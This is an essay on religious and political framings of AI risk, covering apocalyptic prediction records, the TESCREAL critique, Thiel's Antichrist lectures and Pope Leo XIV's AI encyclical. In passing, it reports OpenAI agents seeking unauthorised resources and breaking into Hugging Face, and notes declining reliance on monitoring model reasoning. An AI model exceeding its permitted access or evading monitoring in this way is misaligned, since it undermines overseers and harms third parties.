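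An idea's origin matters more when it explains why people would believe the idea even if it were false. People who fear death have a reason to believe in a technology that would abolish it, so the number of people who believe Kurzweil is poor evidence that he is right. A critic still has to answer his other evidence.

Wishful thinking is a less convincing explanation for the belief that superintelligence would kill everyone. In 2000, Yudkowsky wanted to bring about the singularity as quickly as possible. Within a year he had begun to worry that a highly intelligent machine wouldn't automatically be kind, and he changed the direction of his work. Fear can also spread without good evidence, but his original hope was the more comforting belief.

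### Failed predictions

A stronger version of the argument relies on the record of such predictions instead of their style. Thelot cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the end of the world. All the dates that have passed were wrong. A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance of success on the next attempt by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After 200 failures, the rule gives the next prediction a 1 in 202 chance of being right, or about half a percent.

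The calculation assumes that a forecast about AI belongs in the same group as predictions from scripture. Suppose someone would put the chance of a fast takeoff at 40 percent if the technical arguments can be taken at face value, but at half a percent if they are just another end-time prediction. Her overall estimate is about 30 percent if she thinks there is a one in four chance that the second description is right, and about 4 percent if she thinks the chance is nine in ten. The historical record is a good reason to lower confidence, but how far depends on how likely the AI forecast is to belong in that group, which can't be determined from the record alone.

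Forecasts of superhuman AI have a much shorter record than predictions of religious apocalypse. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century and was wrong. According to CDAMM, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted in 1993 that an intelligence greater than any human's would most likely arrive within thirty years, and by 2030 at the latest. The thirty years ended in 2023, and 2030 is only a few years away. Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that computers would match the processing power of the human brain by 2019. His prediction is hard to assess because there is no agreed estimate of how much processing a brain does.

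The long list of failed apocalyptic predictions is weaker evidence against new predictions than it looks, because nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of human extinction. Any list people could compile would contain only failed predictions of extinction, even if the risk had been quite high. This reasoning doesn't apply to predictions of a golden age or of a disaster with survivors.

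Second, a warning can appear to fail because people acted on it. Before 2000, many people feared that computers would break down when the year changed from 99 to 00. Very few problems occurred, and CDAMM includes the episode in its history of technological apocalypse. But programmers had spent years repairing the software. Some countries that did much less also had few problems, so people still dispute how much the repairs mattered.

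Kurzweil answers the charge that his predictions are religious by saying that he bases them on data. Computing power has grown exponentially for decades, and he thinks his critics are wrong because people naturally expect progress to be linear. But the growth in computing power doesn't show that people will merge with machines or that the universe will become intelligent, which are the parts of his forecast that most resemble religion.

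Yudkowsky and Soares can reply differently. Their argument is about what would happen if someone built a superintelligence, so a missed date can't refute it. This protects their claim from the record of failed predictions but also makes it harder to test. They can still point to observations relevant to parts of it, such as the agents at OpenAI that sought resources nobody had given them.

Predictions that could clearly fail would provide better evidence. If AI systems took over nearly all the research at a leading company and its software was improving no faster two years later, that would be strong evidence against a software-driven explosion. If each doubling in software performance instead came sooner than the last, with the same number of chips and people, someone who had dismissed the idea as religion would have to explain that result.

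Forecasters would also have to accept the result. CenSAMM lists the interpretation of disappointed expectations among the recurring features of millenarian movements. A sceptic might see the same habit in AI 2027, which has moved its dates both later and earlier. However, AI 2027 has also published the predictions it got wrong, which most prophets do not do.

### Gebru and Torres on eugenics

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a more political claim about where these ideas come from. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), they argue that seven movements form a single family of ideologies and drive the race to build AGI. TESCREAL stands for:

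- transhumanism
- extropianism, an early and strongly optimistic form of transhumanism
- singularitarianism, which hopes to bring about a good singularity
- cosmism, which wants intelligence to spread through the universe
- rationalism, in the sense of the community around LessWrong
- effective altruism, which tries to use evidence to do the most good
- longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future

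Gebru and Torres trace this family back to the eugenics movement of the early twentieth century, which tried to improve humanity by controlling who had children. They see the same ideal in the hope for superior posthumans and in the habit of ranking minds by intelligence. They also argue that AGI is an unsafe engineering goal, because nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything.

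Some of the history supports them. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society soon afterwards. In 2002, Bostrom's list of risks to humanity's future included "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that less intelligent people might have more children, although he expected genetic engineering to make the problem irrelevant. Eugenics also had a millenarian side. In the nineteenth century, John Humphrey Noyes matched couples in his Oneida Community in New York for their physical and spiritual qualities, hoping to breed better people. American states sterilised some 60,000 to 70,000 people between 1907 and 1976, many without their consent, according to CDAMM.

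In *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk”*, Ali argues that Geraci's comparison with religion misses the role of race. He connects fears about humanity's survival with a modern crisis of white identity that has older religious roots.

Critics object that Gebru and Torres group together people who want opposite things. Some singularitarians want superintelligence as soon as possible, while MIRI wants a worldwide halt. Many effective altruists spend their money on malaria nets and have no interest in living forever. James Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist, and his co-author Eli Sennesh compared the idea of TESCREAL to a conspiracy theory and complained that it leaves out left-wing futurists. Hughes had earlier given transhumanism a much longer ancestry in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*. He argues that people in many cultures have wanted to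 transform human life, at first through religion and magic, and since the Enlightenment also through science.

The critics are right that seven movements can share an origin and still be distinct. Another important difference is that American states sterilised people against their will, while most transhumanists want each person to choose which technologies to use. Gebru and Torres could answer that this choice means less if a few companies decide which technologies exist.

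The history Gebru and Torres trace also doesn't settle whether superintelligence is dangerous. Hinton and Bengio can worry that people could lose control of a machine without holding any view about posthumans. Gebru and Torres's point about testing is stronger than their history because it would hold even if eugenics had never existed. It gives developers a reason to prefer systems with limited tasks, which some people who fear superintelligence also recommend.

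### Western and Chinese images of AI

If fears about AI came mainly from Christianity, people from other traditions would probably imagine AI differently. The American writer Annalee Newitz discussed this with the Chinese science fiction author Chen Qiufan in a *New Scientist* column summarised by 72news.ru. Newitz argues that Bostrom's idea of superintelligence repeats a Christian picture in which an all-powerful God rules through a class of priests. In this view, Americans who fear AI and those who want to accelerate it are like rival sects disagreeing about what God intends.

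Chen said that Chinese tradition has no single all-powerful God but many gods, who are more like powerful neighbours with official duties. Chinese people therefore tend to imagine AI as a tool, a bureaucrat, an assistant or a member of the family. He thinks their deepest fear is of arriving late to another industrial revolution, whereas Americans ask who will save or condemn them.

*DO AIS LONG FOR A SELF-GENERATING WORLD?*, an essay by a writer who grew up in China, describes a similar experience. The founder of an AI safety company explained his work to the writer with the story of the Golem, a clay figure that came to life and killed its makers. The writer had heard no such story as a child. In the stories from home, gods repaired the sky and the ocean for people. Big Think mentions studies in which China scores low on fear of AI and suggests that Buddhism's long use of new technologies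 may have contributed to this.

China has its own apocalyptic traditions. Followers of the White Lotus, a secret society inspired by the expected arrival of the next Buddha, helped bring down the Mongol dynasty in the fourteenth century. The Taiping Rebellion of 1850 to 1864 mixed Buddhist and Christian hopes for a new age and almost overthrew the Qing dynasty, as CenSAMM recounts. Chinese fiction also includes stories of technological immortality. Ni's *Reimagining Daoist Alchemy, Decolonizing Transhumanism* studies a recent kind of fantasy novel that combines Daoist alchemy with science and technology.

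Chen's contrast may owe as much to recent history as to religion. China industrialised late and suffered for it, so people there have good reason to worry about being late again. Concern about control also extends beyond the West. Andrew Yao, one of China's leading computer scientists, co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* with Hinton, Bengio and others that warned of an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

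Newitz thinks that religious and fictional images eventually affect how governments regulate AI. *Machine god metaphors eat your brain*, a newsletter essay, makes a similar complaint about the debate in Washington, where one side wants to slow AI down before it kills everyone and the other wants to reach the singularity as soon as possible. Both sides expect something godlike, so their debate leaves out much of what matters about existing AI. The essay favors treating AI as a social and cultural technology, but calls for a wider range of views instead of a new orthodoxy.

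How officials picture AI can change which precautions seem obvious to them. Those who picture it as a god will ask about its goals, while those who picture it as a clerk will ask which files it can open, who checks its work and how to suspend it. In July, OpenAI could have limited the damage by asking the second set of questions about its own agents. Those questions would be less useful for a system that could deceive everyone who checked its work, so officials would also need to know its goals.

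## Peter Thiel's Antichrist lectures and Pope Leo XIV's encyclical

Some people use religious language about AI to argue for particular policies. In September 2025, the investor Peter Thiel began a series of four lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, the deceiver whom many Christians expect to rule the world shortly before it ends. Thiel warned that the Antichrist would win power by promising safety from catastrophes, including any that AI might cause. Eight months later, Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical on AI that starts from a different fear, that people will use the technology to treat one another as less than human.

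### Thiel's argument

Thiel co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir. The lectures were private, but recordings leaked. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) reports that he describes himself as a "small-o orthodox Christian" and a "humble classical liberal", and says his fears about the Antichrist are his only departure from classical liberalism.

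Thiel accepts that technology has become dangerous. In an interview with the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, he said that some modern technologies have "an apocalyptic dimension", according to The Independent. A nuclear war or a runaway AI could start in one country and kill people everywhere, so protection seems to require an authority over every country, and he argues that frightened people will agree to one. Nobody could move out of its reach, and no rival state could help those who resisted it. Thiel told the Hoover Institution that Nero and perhaps Napoleon were earlier "types" of the Antichrist, a figure who seeks to dominate the world. Neither man managed to do so, but a world authority could.

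He supports this with two passages from the New Testament. In one, Paul warns that destruction will come suddenly when people are saying "peace and safety". In the other, Jesus tells his followers not to be alarmed when they hear of wars. Thiel concludes that the Antichrist will gain power "by talking about Armageddon non-stop" and then offering protection from it.

Thiel said that people in earlier centuries might have expected the Antichrist to be an evil scientist. Now it would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone "like Greta or Eliezer", according to the recordings quoted by SpaceDaily. He meant the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the second lecture, he called Thunberg, Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom "legionnaires of the Antichrist" because, in his view, they argue for a world government that would stop science.

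Thiel thinks parts of such a government already exist. He pointed to tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions, which make it hard to hide money anywhere. He compared them with a prophecy in Revelation 13, in which nobody can buy or sell without the mark of the beast.

### The katechon

The Second Letter to the Thessalonians describes a force that restrains "the lawless one", traditionally understood as the Antichrist, until the right time, but doesn't identify that force. The Greek word for this restrainer is *katechon*. Early Christians took it to be the Roman Empire, and later writers applied the term to other powers that kept order.

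The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who joined the Nazi party in 1933, made the idea widely known in the twentieth century. He saw the Christian empire as the power that had held back the end of the world, and he preferred a world of several large empires to a single universal order. Farrow, in *Corrupting the Katechon*, traces Thiel's interest in Schmitt to the Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver, who introduced Thiel to these ideas decades ago and has since become one of his critics.

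In an interview quoted in Genealogies of Modernity's *On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part I*, Thiel describes the katechon as a "restraining force that holds back the totalitarian one-world state". He calls the United States the natural candidate for this role today, but also for the Antichrist, because it is "ground zero of the one-world state, ground zero of the resistance" to it.

T-shirts at Thiel's Oxford lectures carried the slogan "Don't immanentize the katechon" (Ferraresi, 2025). It adapts a warning by the philosopher Eric Voegelin, who thought political attempts to build heaven on earth led to disaster. In Thiel's version, the warning is against identifying the katechon, or restrainer, with any particular government or leader. He also fears a union of church and state, and said he hoped for more conflicts between the pope and Vice President J. D. Vance, a Catholic whose Senate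 campaign he had funded.

Thiel's scheme gives little practical guidance because it puts America in both roles. If Congress passed a strict AI law, his listeners could see it as national resistance to a global regime or as the first step toward one. He offers no "systematic formula" for resisting the Antichrist and tells people to think for themselves.

### Can emergency powers become permanent?

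Thiel's political claim doesn't depend on the Bible. People do grant emergency powers that long outlast the emergency. Britain introduced identity cards at the start of the Second World War and kept them until 1952. Thiel complains about the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001. Several of its surveillance powers were due to end in 2005, but Congress kept renewing them, and the last three didn't lapse until 2020.

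In both examples, though, voters, courts and legislatures could still end the powers. A world authority would be harder to remove, especially if obedient AI systems did the work of its police and soldiers. Earlier rulers relied on many people who could refuse to carry out their orders.

Making AI safe may not require a world authority. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has used inspections to limit the spread of nuclear weapons since 1970 without leading to a world government. But it didn't stop North Korea, which withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. This supports part of Thiel's case, because a treaty that countries can leave may not stop the most determined of them, and preventing them from leaving would give whoever enforces it a great deal of power.

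Thiel's fear applies more to the worldwide halt that MIRI wants, which would need enforcement in every country, than to Amodei's waiting period for American companies. Neither proposal would stop "all science". Yudkowsky wants to stop work that could lead to superintelligence, and most of biology, physics and engineering could continue.

To show that a world authority is more dangerous than an unrestrained race to superintelligence, Thiel has to estimate how likely and how bad each outcome is, and he can't get those estimates from the passages in Paul and Matthew. Suppose the race has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and a world authority would reduce this to 2 percent but have a 5 percent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. If both outcomes are equally bad, the authority is the better choice, with a total risk of 7 percent. If the chance of tyranny is 15 percent, the total is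 17 percent and Thiel is right. But if tyranny is only half as bad as extinction, perhaps because people might eventually overthrow it, the 15 percent counts as 7.5, the total falls to 9.5 percent, and the authority is slightly better.

The comparison also leaves out that the race itself could produce the tyranny, for example if a small group controlled an obedient superintelligence. The columnist Ross Douthat made a similar point to Thiel when he suggested that the Antichrist could make good use of Palantir's surveillance technology.

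A fast takeoff would make Thiel's problem worse, because frightened governments might grant broad powers within a week, with no end date. Someone who fears permanent emergency powers therefore has good reason to set up limited institutions before the emergency.

### Thiel's investments

Thiel has a financial interest in how AI is regulated. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, notes that he backed dozens of AI companies early and argues that Palantir's business depends on light regulation. His investment firm, Founders Fund, also invested early in Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons. Lichtenberg sees Thiel's Antichrist as a composite of everyone who would restrict the companies he invests in. Cesarale and Pasquinelli (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Antichrist*, connect the timing of the lectures with investors' worries about an AI bubble.

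Thiel has a conflict of interest, but it doesn't fit all of his argument. Palantir sells to governments, including the security agencies that a powerful state would rely on, so he profits from some of the state power he warns about. He has also opposed regulation on political and economic grounds for about 30 years. He once gave money to Yudkowsky, whom he now treats as a model for the Antichrist, according to Gizmodo.

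Lichtenberg's better objection is that the theory prevents debate about policies. Normally, if an official proposes bad safety tests for AI, a critic can say so and suggest others. But if the official is unknowingly serving the Antichrist, better tests only make her more dangerous. Thiel can reply that he is describing where such policies lead and isn't accusing anyone of evil intentions, but he would still need to show that a particular test leads to that outcome.

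### What theologians reply

The Bible uses the word "antichrist" only in the letters of John, where it has little to do with world government. Seen & Unseen points out that John used "the spirit of the Antichrist" to mean every spirit that doesn't acknowledge Jesus. By this definition, someone's views on AI policy don't show whether they serve the Antichrist.

Much of Thiel's portrait of the Antichrist comes from a story that the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov published in 1900. Solovyov's Antichrist is a gifted humanitarian who unites the world and brings peace. Most Christians accept him. An elder exposes him by asking what he believes about Christ, a question he can't answer. The story supports Thiel's point that a tyrant could be kind and popular. But the elder identifies the Antichrist by his beliefs about Christ, and Solovyov didn't intend readers to suspect all peacemakers.

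Palaver (2025), in *Desacralize the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires!*, argues that Paul didn't write the letter that mentions the restrainer. He favors the explanation that a later author wanted to calm Christians who expected Jesus to return at once and had stopped looking after their ordinary lives. The restrainer is also awkward for believers because, by delaying the Antichrist, it delays the return of Christ.

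Palaver says that the katechon "contains" violence in both senses of the word, since it limits violence by using some. He compares it to older myths in which a god keeps a dragon of chaos tied up. He thinks it is a mistake to treat such a force as holy. People who believe their government is holding back the end of the world can excuse almost anything it does. In March 2024, a Russian council chaired by the head of the Russian Orthodox Church declared the invasion of Ukraine a "holy war" and called Russia a katechon.

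Palaver gives Thiel credit for seeing that a restrainer can turn into the Antichrist, but thinks Thiel still puts too much hope in a Christian statesman to hold back disaster. He prefers the view of Dietrich Bonhoeffer, a German theologian whom the Nazis executed. Bonhoeffer thought that states had to set limits to evil and that God could use them for this, but that they were "not God" and "not without guilt". On this view, an AI regulator could be an ordinary, fallible institution that people can criticise and reform.

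*On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part II*, in Genealogies of Modernity, goes further, arguing that the word "katechon" referred to events now long past and that political actors have applied it to suit themselves ever since. The candidates for Antichrist have also changed often. An article in The Lamp that considers whether Donald Trump could be the Antichrist mentions Attila the Hun, the thirteenth-century emperor Frederick II, the papacy and Napoleon as earlier candidates.

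Thiel took the lectures to Rome in March 2026. The Pontifical University of St. Thomas Aquinas and Pope Leo both distanced themselves from his interpretation, according to *Peter Thiel's Antichrist Tour Steps onto the Pope's Turf* (Chua-Eoan, 2026). Yudkowsky replied, in a statement quoted in Newser's *Peter Thiel Has Thoughts on the Antichrist*, that he understood that authorities from several denominations didn't consider it compatible with ordinary Christian belief to identify the Antichrist with proposals to regulate AI.

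Thiel looked to an earlier pope for support. In *The Pope and the Antichrist*, published in First Things, he and Sam Wolfe argue that Benedict XVI privately believed he was living in the end times. Their best evidence is a 2015 letter in which Benedict wrote that "the power of the Antichrist is expanding". They think he suspected his former colleague Hans Küng, who wanted the world's religions to agree on a shared ethic for the sake of peace.

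The quotations show that Benedict took the Antichrist seriously, but not that he would have seen one in an AI regulator. The essay mentions AI only in passing. In the 2018 interview that Thiel and Wolfe also quote, Benedict complained that modern society punishes people who oppose its anti-Christian creed. Appia Institute's *Thiel, Pope Benedict, and the Fate of U.S. Catholicism* (2026) rejects their reading of him.

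### The opposite reading

The English writer Paul Kingsnorth, a critic of modern technology, also connects AI with the Antichrist. In November 2025, he said on Douthat's podcast that the steady advance of technology would bring about beings like the Antichrist, false prophets that imitate the second coming of Christ. Thiel had predicted nearly the opposite on the same podcast in June, according to Vesti.bg's version of a New York Times article. He expected the Antichrist to lead people away from technology by promising to save them from it.

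Thiel and Kingsnorth can both find support in the same passages of the Bible. Thiel applies the phrase "peace and safety" to regulators, but it fits an AI company just as well if the company promises to end disease and poverty and to keep its product under control. Thiel connects the mark of the beast with financial surveillance, but the verse just before it, in which people must worship an image that has been made to speak, suits Kingsnorth's view better. In the same month as Kingsnorth's interview, the podcaster Joe Rogan wondered aloud whether Jesus might return as an AI, which is close to the imitation that Kingsnorth fears.

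Christians have a reason to slow AI down or refuse to use it if Kingsnorth is right, but a reason to resist anyone with the power to slow it down if Thiel is right. The text doesn't mention AI companies or regulators, so it can't be used to settle which man is right.

People who agree about AI's part in the end times can still disagree about policy. Joseph Hutchinson, a 74-year-old Baptist pastor in South Carolina, told his congregation that "AI wants to be God" and linked its surveillance powers to the Book of Revelation, according to a column in Mint. He is ready for the rapture and worries mainly about people who aren't. His view of AI is close to Kingsnorth's, but he hopes it will cure illnesses, and he agrees with Trump that America shouldn't slow down and let China get ahead.

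### Pope Leo's encyclical

An encyclical is a formal letter in which a pope sets out Catholic teaching. Leo's, *Magnifica Humanitas* (Latin for "magnificent humanity"), concerns "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". He signed it on 15 May 2026 and published it ten days later. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) indicates that the signing date was deliberate, noting that it was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII defended fair wages and workers' associations during the Industrial Revolution. Leo XIV has said that he took the name partly because AI is bringing another such revolution.

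Leo placed AI in a tradition of teaching about work, property and power by choosing that anniversary for his encyclical. The tradition assumes that history will continue and that people can improve their institutions, whereas Thiel's lectures place AI near the end of history.

Leo's main biblical image is the Tower of Babel. In Genesis, people try to build a tower that reaches heaven, and God stops them by confusing their language and scattering them. Leo uses the story to warn against "building a future that excludes God and reduces the other to a means". He calls this an ancient temptation in a new technical form. A company would give in to this temptation if it treated its workers or users only as sources of data and profit, even if its AI followed its instructions exactly.

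The story of Babel could also support Thiel's argument. The builders all speak one language and work on a single project, and God responds by dividing them. Leo reads this as a warning against pride in what people can build, but a reader worried about world government could read it as a warning against uniting humanity under one authority.

On Leo's account of human dignity, a superintelligence would not make people less valuable. A passage quoted in USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* describes every person as "unique and irreplaceable". A person with dementia is therefore as irreplaceable as a brilliant physicist, even if a machine is more intelligent than both. Geoffrey Hinton has predicted that religion will be in trouble once machines think for themselves, because people may stop believing that God made them in his own image. He would have a point if human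 worth depended on intelligence, since a superintelligence would then be worth more than any person.

The appeal to human dignity offers a good deal of guidance on how people should treat one another after takeoff, but little on whether they would still be in charge. An AI pursuing some other goal wouldn't necessarily respect human dignity just because people had it.

Leo also calls on the world to "disarm" AI, as the American bishops' headline suggests. Disarming AI can mean keeping it out of weapons or ending an arms race among its developers, and neither would require halting development. Lichtenberg writes that Thiel has reportedly extended his argument to Leo, because the pope's openness to regulation would make him an unwitting helper of the Antichrist.

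Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, spoke at the presentation of the encyclical, and church leaders had by then been meeting technology executives for almost a decade. Such meetings can inform the Church, but they also let companies try to influence it. The Mint column cites a New York Times report that Anthropic had tried and failed to change the Vatican's view on whether AI could be conscious. Altman responded that he was "very uncomfortable" with people giving AI models religious force, and called it a safety issue.

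### Evangelical, Baptist and Jewish voices

Protestant groups followed with statements of their own. The Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.) held a meeting on AI in August, and the National Association of Evangelicals issued a policy statement that autumn. In its guidance, the association starts from the same verses in Genesis about the image of God, concludes that the development, use and regulation of AI must all respect human dignity, and asks Congress and the states to protect the most vulnerable people. Its president, Walter Kim, says that AI raises the question "what does it mean to be human?"

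Southern Baptist leaders wrote mainly for ministers. Their *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (Lifeway, 2026) denies that technology is morally neutral and tells ministers to oppose deception. Yaffee's *‘No machine bears the image of God’* (2026) reports that in November, the mission board of Alabama's Baptists reminded believers that AI is a tool that doesn't replace faith in God or the Bible. These concerns are closer to a pastor's daily decisions, such as whether to let a chatbot write a sermon, than to superintelligence.

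Christian and Jewish leaders addressed control more directly in a statement they signed in Rome in October 2025. They called for AI to remain under human control and within ethical limits that prevent harm, according to Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*. Kim and the Israeli philosopher Micah Goodman both signed it. In *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI*, Kim (2026) describes five principles, including accuracy, and argues that "we must shape AI before it shapes us".

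In their essay, Thiel and Wolfe compare Küng's hope for a shared ethic among the religions with the programme of Solovyov's Antichrist. By that standard, even the agreement between rabbis and pastors on rules for AI would look suspicious. A simpler explanation for their agreement is that people of different faiths can see the same danger.

### Trust and delay

Which story believers accept affects whom they trust. Thiel directs their suspicion at officials and activists, while many church leaders direct it at AI companies. Some of those leaders told the Mint columnist that the industry had failed to keep social media from becoming harmful. Others saw arrogance in executives who expect to become very rich from AI and say it is safe only in their hands. The philosopher Meghan Sullivan of the University of Notre Dame expects churches to give worried people a way to organise. This could matter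 in American politics, because many evangelicals support a president who rejects a slowdown.

People who see delay as a duty also respond to new evidence differently from those who see it as a danger. OpenAI's chief scientist has reported that his company can rely less and less on monitoring its models' reasoning. Someone who follows Kingsnorth would take this as another reason to stop, while someone who follows Thiel might suspect that officials will use it as an excuse for more control, even if the report is accurate.

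Religious leaders can say what control of AI is for and who should have it, but keeping control is a practical problem. The leaders who met in Rome wanted AI to remain under human control. OpenAI wanted that too, but its agents still broke into Hugging Face. We need measurements to find out whether the returns to AI research are above 1, how long a training run will take in 2028 and how often a monitor misses a lie. We can't work these out from an account of the Antichrist or of human dignity.
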